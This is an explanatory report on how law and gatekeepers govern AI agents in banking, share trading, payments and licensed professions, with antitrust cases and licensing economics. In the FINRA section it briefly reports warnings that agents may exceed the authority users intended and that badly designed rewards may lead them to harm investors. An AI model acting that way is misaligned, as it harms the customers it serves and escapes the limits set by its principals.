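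The company behind the agent needs a licence if it handles customers' money. To take deposits, it needs a bank or credit union charter. A company that accepts money from one person and passes it to another is usually a money transmitter, which must register with the US Treasury and get a licence in nearly every state. Most agents avoid this requirement because they only tell the customer's bank to pay, and the money never belongs to the agent's maker.

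The collapse of Synapse in 2024 shows why it matters who holds the money and the records. Synapse was a technology company that tracked customers' balances for finance apps and the banks they used. Unlike the banks, it had no banking licence. When it went bankrupt, its records did not match the banks', and more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings. A court-appointed trustee estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million.

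### Who counts as an adviser or a broker

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading and advice about shares. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as anyone "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Both laws apply to companies as well as individuals. A program is neither, so any duty to register falls on its supplier.

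The table applies the two definitions to an agent from a supplier that has not registered. Only the first row is certain.

| What the agent does | Is its supplier an investment adviser? | Is its supplier a broker? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how the tax on share sales works | No | No |
| Tells the mother which of her shares to sell, for a monthly fee | Probably, because she pays for advice about her own holdings | Probably not, because she places the order |
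| Passes her exact order to her brokerage | Probably not, because it gives no advice | Probably not, unless it earns a commission |
| Chooses and places trades by itself | Probably, if she pays for it | Possibly, especially if it earns a fee on each trade |

U.S. law exempts publishers from registering as investment advisers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. An agent that reads a customer's account before it answers is hard to compare to such a newsletter. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because its subscribers pay for help with many subjects, from recipes to tax, and the supplier can argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice.

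To decide whether a company is a broker, courts consider whether it takes commissions, handles customers' assets or finds them trades. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had acted as an unregistered broker by supplying wallet software that helped users find prices and send their own trades. SEC staff set out their view of such software in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Crypto User Interfaces*, a supplier is more likely to be a broker-dealer if it designs discretion into the software. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, added that a wallet does not become a broker just by transmitting a user's instructions. An AI agent fits that description only when it carries out exact orders, but customers want one mainly because it can use discretion.

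Robinhood is already a registered broker-dealer, and a broker that recommends a trade must act in the customer's best interest. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that consulting one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a friend does not place trades in the customer's account unsupervised. Robinhood also selects which models to offer and plans to charge for using most of them. Its best argument is that the customer chooses the model, writes the instructions and can insist on approving each trade.

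In a letter of 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC when an agent's developer must register, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They noted that platforms which let customers connect outside agents disclaim any role in supervising, monitoring or auditing the agents. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has resisted the idea that AI needs a new system of regulation, but FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* lists how the broker-dealer definitions apply to trading software as one of four areas where he may propose rules.

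### Automated advisers

Programs have managed the public's savings since about 2010, when Betterment opened to customers. An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, collects a customer's age, income and tolerance for losses, then buys a mix of low-cost funds and adjusts it as prices move. Betterment registered as an investment adviser, and an affiliated broker-dealer handles the trades. The program itself is not registered, and no human has to approve its individual decisions. In 2017 SEC staff confirmed that robo-advisers, like human advisers, owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first.

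Human advisers typically charge about 1% of a client's assets a year. Betterment and its early rival Wealthfront, which use programs to manage clients' money, have long charged about 0.25%, so a client with $100,000 pays $250 instead of $1,000. The cheaper service is narrower, since a human adviser may also help with a will or talk a frightened client out of selling. Human advisers' usual fee has barely changed, which suggests that the programs mostly gave customers a cheaper option without forcing older firms to cut prices. A rule like California's for clinics, which bars AI from independently performing a licensed person's tasks, would have denied clients that option.

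Registration does not certify an adviser's skill, and an advisory firm that describes itself as registered has to tell clients so. Registration also did not prevent serious faults in the automated services. Wealthfront said it monitored accounts for wash sales, which can cancel a tax benefit, but for more than three years it did not. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in its tax programme, and Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in 2018. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. The service held a large share of each portfolio in cash, on which Schwab earned interest, and the SEC alleged that the companies had not told clients how much this was likely to cost them. Human advisers also harm clients, as their disciplinary records show, but usually only a few at a time.

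In both cases, registration allowed the SEC to examine the company, read its records and penalise it for the faults. This was expensive for Schwab, but the SEC acted only after clients had been exposed to the faults for years.

### Automatic limits and the Knight Capital failure

The SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulate the broker-dealer that sells the parents' shares. The industry funds FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a system of supervision suited to its business. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also lists a rule that requires certain people who work for brokers to register personally if they design or significantly change a trading algorithm. A Robinhood customer who asks an agent to devise a strategy does not work for the broker, and neither does the agent, so the registration rule does not obviously apply to anyone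 involved.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, deals with trading at machine speed. Before the SEC adopted it in 2010, some brokers let large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without checking them first, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning program that places 1,000 orders a second. If each order were for 300 shares at $20, the program would place $720 million in orders in two minutes.

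The rule ended naked access. Before an order goes to an exchange, the broker's controls must be designed to stop it if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate another order;
- it breaks a rule that applies before trading, or the customer may not trade that security;
- it comes from someone without authority to use the system.

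The broker must keep direct control of these checks and cannot simply accept a customer's assurances. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke the rule within about a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the cause was an old function called Power Peg, which sent small orders to fill a larger one and used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never retested the function.

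In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to install it on one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth still had the old code and kept sending small orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

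Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but they did not usually read such messages. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule.

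The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block would have acted almost at once, faster than any person could. The chief executive's annual certificate did not make up for the missing block, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. He did not notice the difference when he signed it.

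A later mistake at Citigroup in London shows the difference between an automatic block and a warning to a human. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader also received a pop-up with 711 warnings, but could dismiss it without reading them all. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024.

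A gate can therefore keep up with software, with almost no burden on honest customers, if it checks something a computer can measure. But the checks in the market access rule are crude. If the parents' agent misread their instructions and sold $40,000 of the wrong shares, the order would pass every check. The limits also apply to each customer and each broker separately, so they would not stop 100,000 agents from all selling the same share on the same morning. Foster and Sherman raise this risk of herding in their letter. Exchanges halt trading after very large price falls, but by then many customers have already sold at a loss.

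Robinhood has added protections that the rule does not require. Its agents trade from a separate account, and customers can cap how much an agent may trade at a time. Customers can also choose to approve every trade, but few could do so for a busy agent. Roberts reports that by late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version of the service, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If all those transactions came from these accounts, each account averaged close to 200 a day. A cap limits the customer's loss at any trading volume, even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

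### Guidance for brokers and banks

FINRA first discussed AI agents in the annual oversight report it published on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on AI, warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, that their reasoning may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to make decisions that hurt investors. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict an agent's actions and where to involve a human. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post that Orrick (2026) dates to 27 January, reported that brokers were beginning to explore agents that devise strategies and execute trades.

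Ruppert's post states that none of this creates a new requirement. Brokers still have to supervise their business, but they have no equivalent of the market access rule's list of checks for an agent's decisions. Brian Daly, who ran the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, was more definite about those firms. He said in January 2026 that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was speaking about how advisers vote their clients' shares, and the remark was not a rule. Robo-advisers have carried out their own recommendations for over a decade.

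Banks have even less guidance on AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models, the statistical methods that banks use for tasks such as scoring loan applicants. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must work out the concerns about agents for themselves. The regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

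The omission matters less because the guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the OCC says that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The laws on identity checks and money laundering apply whether a clerk or an agent handles the payment. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidance leaves each bank responsible for governing the systems outside its scope. The paper also describes how staff can relax an agent's confirmation requirements a little at a time until it has far more authority than it had in the cautious pilot that managers approved. The lack of official guidance may instead keep customers' own agents out, because a compliance officer who has no approved way to admit outside software can always refuse it.

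### Who may read the account

Before the parents' agent pays a deposit, it should check that the account has enough money. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives Americans a right to their own financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau didn't write detailed rules for it until October 2024. Under those rules, banks would have had to share balances, transactions and payment details, free of charge, with a company the customer had authorised. The company could have used the data only as needed to provide the service the customer had chosen, and would have had to renew the customer's permission every year.

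Bank groups sued immediately. The bureau's new leadership decided in 2025 to rewrite the rule, and that October a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the existing version until it finished the new one.

Part of the dispute is about who may ask for the data on a customer's behalf. The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. The definition was not written with AI agents in mind, but the companies that supply them could try to rely on it. Banks have argued for a narrower reading, and the bureau has asked whether representatives should have to owe the customer a fiduciary duty. This requirement might be useful because it would shut out AI companies that disclaim all responsibility for what their agents do.

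The other main dispute is over whether banks can charge for access to account data. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told the companies that collect this data for finance apps that it would start charging them. By November it had reached agreements with companies responsible for more than 95% of the data requests to its systems. The bank had a reason to object to free access, because data companies made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and customers had initiated only 13% of them, according to an internal memo that CNBC obtained. Agents that check accounts around the clock could add many more requests.

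But the fee, like the charges for court records, does not screen out careless companies. JPMorgan also competes with some of the payment apps that depend on the data. Charging for each request could give an agent's supplier a reason to skip the final balance check before a payment. Parents who let the agent use their own login avoid the fee, but the bank may block the agent.

The European Union licenses access instead. Since 2018, under its second Payment Services Directive, a company that reads accounts or starts payments for customers must get approval from a national regulator and carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. Banks must then give the company access to those accounts without charging for it or requiring a contract. Customers confirm their identity to the bank with two factors when they first connect an account and usually for each payment. Britain kept these rules when it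 left the EU. It also lets customers approve some series of payments with a single authorisation, up to a limit they set.

Under the European approach, a public official decides which companies get access to accounts, instead of banks that may compete with them. The official can also withdraw a company's licence. A small developer still has to spend time and money to qualify. The licence covers security and responsibility for losses, but not whether an agent gives sensible advice about the money.

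### How a shop recognises an agent

Online shops block automated visitors because criminals use bots to test stolen cards. A shop that wants to sell to legitimate AI agents has to distinguish them from those bots. The card network Visa published a method for doing this, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025.

A company that Visa has approved holds a private cryptographic key, and Visa lists the matching public key in a directory. When the company's agent visits a shop, it signs its request with the private key. The shop checks the signature against the public key and then lets the agent browse or pay. The signature is tied to that shop and page and soon expires, so a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

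A valid signature proves which company's agent is contacting the shop, but not that the customer wanted what the agent is buying. It improves safety mainly because Visa can withdraw its approval of a faulty agent, after which every participating shop could turn away every copy of it. But that decision would be Visa's, and Visa earns fees on card payments that it would lose if agents started paying by bank transfer. Shops can accept agents that Visa has not approved, but a shop worried about stolen cards has little reason to take the risk.

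## Antitrust cases: what courts found when gatekeepers were sued

Like Visa, many gatekeepers stand to gain from keeping someone out, and antitrust law gives the people they exclude a way to challenge them. Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits using improper means to gain or keep a monopoly. The leading cases involve human rivals and ordinary software, but courts would start from the same rules if a licensing board or an MLS shut out an AI agent.

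### When the state's approval protects a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper that carries out state policy may have a complete defence against a federal antitrust claim. This defence, state-action immunity, protects some state-authorised restraints of trade and comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). In that case, a raisin producer challenged a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price. Private companies that agreed to do this would have broken the law, but a commission appointed by the governor had approved the programme after public hearings. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves.

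The modern test for whether a state's restriction on competition is immune from antitrust law comes from *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California made wholesalers charge prices that wine producers had chosen, and accused a distributor called Midcal of selling 27 cases of Gallo wine for less. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that, for immunity, the state must clearly express a policy of restricting competition and actively supervise the restriction. California's policy was clear, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable, so the programme was not immune.

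A state's chance to object to jointly set prices is not enough supervision to make the companies that set them immune from antitrust law. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), title insurers had jointly set their rates and filed them with state insurance offices, and the rates took effect unless an office rejected them within a set period. The Supreme Court denied the insurers immunity in Wisconsin and Montana, where officials had at most checked the arithmetic.

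Several restrictions have survived antitrust challenges. The *Midcal* opinion describes a California law that let existing car dealers protest against a new competitor nearby. The law survived because the state held a hearing on each protest. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed trucking companies in four southern states to propose their rates jointly, after the federal government conceded that the states supervised them adequately. In 1977 the Court held that Arizona's ban on advertising by lawyers was immune from antitrust law because the state's highest court had adopted the ban and reviewed it in disciplinary cases. The same decision nevertheless struck down the ban for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

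None of these rulings found that the restriction was good for customers. Courts ask whether the state really made the decision, not whether the decision was wise. Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, therefore goes too far when he writes in The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Public Access to Essential Professional Services* that states' licensing requirements "are violating federal antitrust laws". A restriction that a legislature enacted itself, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, is immune even if it only raises prices. Winston's charge fits better where members of a profession add their own restrictions.

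### Professionals who police their rivals

In 1971 a couple named Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender insisted on title insurance, which required a title search, and only a Virginia lawyer could legally do one. The first lawyer they contacted quoted 1% of the property's value, the fee in the county bar association's minimum-fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. The state bar had warned that habitually undercutting a local schedule raised a presumption of misconduct.

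In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that bar associations had fixed prices through a schedule of lawyers' fees. The associations had argued that the schedule was only advisory and that lawyers, as members of a learned profession, serve the community rather than pursue profit. But a state bar report on fees had opened with the complaint that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession". The associations had no antitrust immunity, because Virginia's highest court had never required the fees and had told lawyers not to be controlled by fee schedules.

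The decision ended minimum-fee schedules, so home buyers could now look for a cheaper lawyer. They still had to hire one, because the court did not question the rule that only a lawyer could search a title.

The best-known case about a licensing board concerned teeth whitening. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, non-dentists began offering whitening at lower prices, often from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices, and few mentioned possible harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also suggested that mall operators expel the kiosks. The non-dentists then left the market.

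State law did not define teeth whitening as dentistry. The board could have asked a judge to decide, or proposed a rule for an independent state commission to review, but it did neither. It argued that the letters protected public safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, rejected this defence and cited "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. Eight of the ten board members who served during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

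In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board had no immunity from antitrust law. A licensing board controlled by people who practise the occupation is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor may not compete in the same market, and must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually decide whether to let it stand. The board admitted that nobody had supervised the letters.

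In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Justice Alito objected that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act, and that a dental board made up of accountants would be less biased but also less competent. He did not deny that the board may have served dentists rather than the public. He also called the majority's test for capture crude, since an industry can influence regulators in many ways without holding seats on the board. This criticism is fair, but the majority's test lets states keep practitioners on their boards as long as someone without a stake in the profession reviews their decisions. Georgia, for example, passed a law in 2016 that lets its governor review and veto licensing boards' rules.

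LegalZoom used the dental ruling within months, suing North Carolina's state bar in June 2015 for $10.5 million. The bar had treated the company's document software as the unauthorised practice of law and refused to register its prepaid legal plans. The bar said it worried that customers would rely on faulty documents. The two sides settled in October. LegalZoom could keep selling documents if a North Carolina lawyer reviewed each blank template, customers saw a notice that forms do not replace a lawyer's advice, and the company did not disclaim liability. The legislature wrote similar conditions into law in 2016.

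No court decided whether the bar had broken antitrust law or whether LegalZoom's documents were any good. But the settlement replaced a near-prohibition with review by a lawyer, which is much less burdensome because thousands of customers will use the same template. If an AI agent writes each document from scratch, there is no template to review, so a similar settlement would have to rely on testing the system or sampling its work.

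### The Texas rule against prescribing by phone

Teladoc's dispute with the Texas Medical Board is the case most like the inhaler renewal. Patients called Teladoc, and a licensed doctor read their records, phoned them back and could prescribe some drugs. In 2011 the board told Teladoc that its doctors had to examine patients face to face before prescribing. A state appeals court found that the board had changed its rule without following the proper procedure. The board then issued an emergency rule, which another judge blocked. In April 2015 the board formally adopted the requirement, and Teladoc sued under the Sherman Act.

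In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the board defended its rule by arguing that physical examinations improve care. One of its witnesses described a Teladoc doctor who had treated a patient's ear pain with antibiotic drops; a later examination found a sinus infection. Teladoc responded with the example of a patient with early signs of a heart attack, whom one of its doctors had sent to hospital. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas called the board's evidence essentially anecdotal and noted that Teladoc's doctors already had to meet the same standard of care as other Texas doctors. A Teladoc consultation typically cost $40, compared with $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of the patients had no regular physician. The judge blocked the rule in May while the case continued.

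The ruling was preliminary, and the board had chosen not to argue immunity at that stage. Teladoc's evidence on quality also had gaps. Its expert cited research finding that doctors often prescribe antibiotics improperly after seeing a patient in person, but this does not show that they do better by phone.

The board did claim immunity when it later asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas to dismiss the case. The judge refused in December 2015. Texas courts and legislators could review the board's rules in some ways, but the judge found that this fell short of active supervision, so formal rulemaking was not enough to give the board immunity. Health Law Advisor's *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards* reported the board's plan to appeal and called a reversal highly unlikely. The board dropped its appeal in 2016, and in 2017 the legislature allowed doctors to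 treat new patients remotely without an in-person examination. Teladoc then ended its lawsuit, so there was never a trial on whether the rule would have made patients safer.

### Private databases and networks

A multiple listing service (MLS) is a private body, so it cannot usually claim state-action immunity. Courts judge most of its restrictions under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show either that a restriction harmed competition, or that the group behind it had significant market power and the restriction was likely to harm competition. The group can then argue that the restriction has benefits, such as a better service, but not that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider that defence.

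In September 2005, the Justice Department sued the National Association of Realtors (NAR) over a 2003 policy that let brokers withhold their listings from competitors' websites. The policy affected licensed brokers who belonged to a multiple listing service (MLS) and showed its listings to their customers on password-protected websites. Other brokers could already send customers the same listings by hand, fax or email, and in 2001 a senior NAR official had written that one of these websites complied with the rules.

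The National Association of Realtors (NAR) had a policy that let brokers keep their listings off competitors' websites. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2008), brokers did so more than fifty times in fourteen markets. In Emporia, Kansas, almost all of them filled in the opt-out forms in the same room at the same time. NAR said the policy was essential to the survival of multiple listing services (MLSs), but the department replied that MLSs without it worked just as well. The parties settled six weeks before trial, so this is only one side's account.

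The final judgment in *U.S. v. National Association of Realtors*, dated 18 November 2008 on the Justice Department's case page, lasted ten years. It prohibited brokers from withholding listings from rival websites, but individual sellers could still keep their homes off the internet, which protected their privacy. The judgment helped only licensed brokers and gave independent software companies no right to the listing data.

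Around the same time, Realcomp, an MLS in southeastern Michigan, was withholding discount listings from public websites. Under a discount listing, the seller typically paid a broker a flat fee and did some of the work. Halving the usual 6% commission on a $200,000 house, for example, would save the seller $6,000. Realcomp argued that discount sellers were free-riding on a service that other members paid for. An administrative judge at the FTC ruled for Realcomp in 2007, but the commissioners unanimously overruled him. In *Realcomp II, Ltd. v. FTC* (2011), the Sixth Circuit upheld the commissioners' decision. It found no free-riding, because every discount seller hired a broker who paid the same dues as other members.

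The FTC's economist found that the share of discount listings fell from about 1.5% to 0.75% after Realcomp's restrictions began. Similar cities without restrictions averaged 5.6%, and cities with them averaged 1.4%. But in Dayton, the city most like Detroit, the share was only 1.24%, compared with Realcomp's 1.01% over the same years. The economist's statistical models implied that the restrictions had cut the share by more than five percentage points. The evidence supports the claim that Realcomp's policies suppressed discount listings, but the size of the effect is largely unclear. The Sixth Circuit had to defer to the commissioners on the facts, so it did not have to decide which expert was right.

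The Supreme Court declined to hear Realcomp's appeal in October 2011. According to the FTC, its order requires Realcomp to give members non-discriminatory access for discount listings and to stop keeping those listings off public websites.

In 2019 the FTC sued Surescripts, the electronic prescription network, over its contracts rather than its access rules. The agency alleged that Surescripts handled at least 95% of electronic prescriptions and kept that position by charging customers more if they also used a rival. Surescripts said its prices were loyalty discounts. A federal judge ruled in March 2023 that Surescripts had monopoly power, but the company settled that July, before any trial on whether it had abused that power. The settlement restricted exclusive dealing but left in place the certification and identity checks that screen who may send a prescription.

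Private gatekeepers sometimes win antitrust cases. The California Dental Association restricted its members' advertisements about discounts and quality, and the FTC found the restrictions unlawful after a brief analysis. In 1999 the Supreme Court sent the case back by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that patients find it hard to compare dentists, so limits on misleading claims might help them. An appeals court then ruled for the association because the FTC had not proved any harm to competition.

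REX, a discount brokerage that avoided MLSs, lost its suit against Zillow and NAR in 2025. Zillow had moved REX's homes to a separate tab to follow MLS rules against mixing members' listings with others. A federal appeals court rejected REX's claim of an illegal agreement because NAR's version of the rule was optional for each MLS. NAR had made a similar argument in the Justice Department's case, saying that brokers were free to choose whether to withhold their listings, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit on that ground. An AI company facing a rule that each MLS may adopt or ignore could not be sure which approach a court would take.

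### The commission verdict and its effect on prices

On 31 October 2023, a Missouri jury found that the National Association of Realtors (NAR) and several large brokerages had conspired to inflate commissions. It set damages at almost $1.8 billion, the largest verdict against real estate gatekeepers. NAR's rules required a broker who listed a home on a multiple listing service (MLS) to offer some payment to the buyer's broker. Home sellers argued that this made them pay the buyer's broker and kept commissions high, because brokers could steer buyers away from homes where that payment was low. NAR said the system helped buyers who could not afford to pay a broker themselves.

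NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million and changed its rules that August. MLSs no longer carry offers of payment to buyers' brokers, and a buyer must sign a written agreement about the fee before touring a home with a broker. Sellers may still offer to pay the buyer's broker, but only outside the MLS.

The jury found that the rule had raised commissions, but they have barely moved since the rule was removed. Redfin, an online brokerage, reported that buyers' brokers earned an average of 2.43% in the second quarter of 2025, up from 2.38% a year earlier, an increase of $200 on a $400,000 house. A national average cannot isolate the settlement's effect, since a slow market may have made sellers more willing to pay, but it shows no sign of the large drop that some observers had predicted. Many sellers probably kept paying because they feared losing buyers, and the old percentage remained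 a convenient starting point.

The change could matter more to a family with an AI agent. Under the usual listing contract that the Sixth Circuit described, the seller's broker kept the whole commission when a buyer had no broker, so the family would have saved nothing by having software do the search. They can now ask the seller for a lower price instead of a payment to a buyer's broker. At 2.43%, that could save them up to $9,720 on a $400,000 house. They would still have to persuade the seller, whose contract may let the listing broker keep the money.

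### What the lawsuits can establish

Lawsuits are unusually good at revealing motive, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. An outsider could not easily have learned that North Carolina's dentists complained mainly about prices, or that a board official talked of "going forth to do battle" with teeth whiteners. Lawsuits also provide good evidence of exclusion, such as the whiteners' departure from the state.

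The cases provide much less evidence about quality, because a gatekeeper with a selfish motive can still be right about safety. Courts usually rule on whether the gatekeeper has proved its justification. If it hasn't, that doesn't mean the court found that customers would have been just as safe without the restriction. Settlements ended the cases against NAR (in 2008), Surescripts and the North Carolina bar before anyone fully tested the arguments about quality and safety. The court in *Realcomp* measured the number of discount listings but not whether sellers who used them were satisfied or got a worse price.

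The cases also cannot show how common abuse is. Lawyers choose defendants who look guilty and have enough money to pay. Gatekeepers that work well are not sued, and neither are harmful ones whose victims each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. State-action immunity distorts the sample further. If a legislature imposed the restriction, a court will normally dismiss the case before anyone examines the evidence on safety. Legislatures imposed most basic licensing requirements in medicine and law, so antitrust cases reveal far more about the restrictions that boards and trade associations add than about the licences themselves.

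### If the gatekeeper shuts out an AI service

If a medical board with a majority of practising doctors wants to stop an AI service that renews prescriptions, or a multiple listing service (MLS) wants to cut off an AI service that searches for homes, its antitrust risk depends heavily on who makes the final decision.

| How the service is stopped | Who decides | Antitrust position |
|---|---|---|
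| The legislature bans AI renewals | Elected legislators | Immune |
| The medical board asks a court to enforce the licensing law | A judge | Little risk, unless the lawsuit is a sham |
| The board adopts a rule that an independent official reviews and approves | The official | Probably immune, if a statute clearly allows the restriction |
| The board sends threatening letters on its own authority | Practising doctors | Probably not immune |
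| The MLS withdraws its data | Brokers | Not immune, so the result depends on the effect on competition |

A medical board would more easily show a clear state policy than the dental board did, because state laws expressly reserve prescribing to licensed people. The policy is less clear if the AI agent only fills in a renewal request for a doctor to approve. A board may also object and leave the decision to other officials, as Utah's medical board did over an AI pilot, since persuading the government to act does not normally violate antitrust law.

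Without immunity, the medical board would have to defend its decision on the evidence. It has a serious argument, since a wrong drug can do permanent harm. But the Teladoc ruling suggests a few anecdotes about bad outcomes would not be enough. The board would need data on how often the AI service made dangerous errors, and preferably on how often doctors made them on similar renewals.

The MLS could not rely on the state's authority, and its safety argument is weaker because most of the data is already public. If it let members send listings by email but not through an AI app, its rule would resemble the discrimination the Justice Department challenged in 2005. Its position would be stronger if it applied the same conditions to every service, such as removing sold homes promptly and keeping brokers' private notes confidential. It could probably also refuse a developer without a broker's licence,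 because courts let an MLS set reasonable membership requirements. The developer would still have to prove harm to competition, which Zillow failed to do at an early stage of the Chicago listing dispute.

The medical board therefore has the better defence, provided an independent official actually reviews its decision. It could then win without proving that the AI service is dangerous. The official must consider the substance of the decision but does not have to reach the right answer, so a state could lawfully keep out an AI service that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors.

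## Statistical studies of what licensing does to price and quality

Lawsuits over licensing usually end before anyone measures whether customers would have been worse off without the restriction. Economists have tried to measure this using differences in which occupations US states license and when they change their rules. Their studies cover human workers, from midwives to Uber drivers, and are the best available evidence on how licensing affects price and quality.

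### How economists isolate the effect of a licence

The simplest comparison is between workers with and without a licence. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that licensed workers earn about 30% more on average. But licensed workers are also older and better educated, so part of that gap would probably exist without licences.

Kleiner and Soltas compared states. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. Suppose dental assistants earn $24 an hour in Minnesota and $20 in Wisconsin, while workers in occupations that neither state licenses earn $1 more in Minnesota. The licence would account for $3 of the $4 gap. Kleiner and Soltas made this kind of comparison across more than 20,000 combinations of state and occupation. They had no complete list of state rules, so they used the share of workers in each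 combination who told a government survey that they held a licence.

This method fails if states license an occupation for reasons that also affect its pay. A trade association strong enough to win a licensing law may also be able to raise its members' pay in other ways, and Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that they do not entirely understand why state rules differ. Some survey respondents also misreport whether they have a licence. Only 66% of practical nurses said they had one, though every state licenses the occupation. Kleiner and Soltas think errors like this make their estimates modestly too large.

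Other economists track a place before and after it changes its licensing rules and compare it with places that kept theirs. This controls for permanent differences between places, but the estimated effect of licensing may include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. For example, a city that began to license midwives in 1915 might also have opened a maternity clinic that year. New laws often exempt people already in the trade, as West Virginia's did for experienced doctors, so the full effect on quality may take decades to appear.

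Records from online platforms and hospitals cover individual jobs, and often what happened to the customer afterwards. They can mislead because workers with different training get different cases. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to its most qualified doctors, those doctors' patients may die most often.

### Higher prices and fewer workers

In 2015 the Obama White House reviewed the research and reported that stricter licensing raised prices by 3 to 16%. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, quotes some of the results. Stricter rules for dental hygienists and assistants made a dental visit 7 to 11% more expensive. Stricter rules for nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, raised the price of a child's routine check-up by as much as 16%. Both results compare strict rules with looser ones, so they do not measure what a check-up would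 cost if anyone could offer one.

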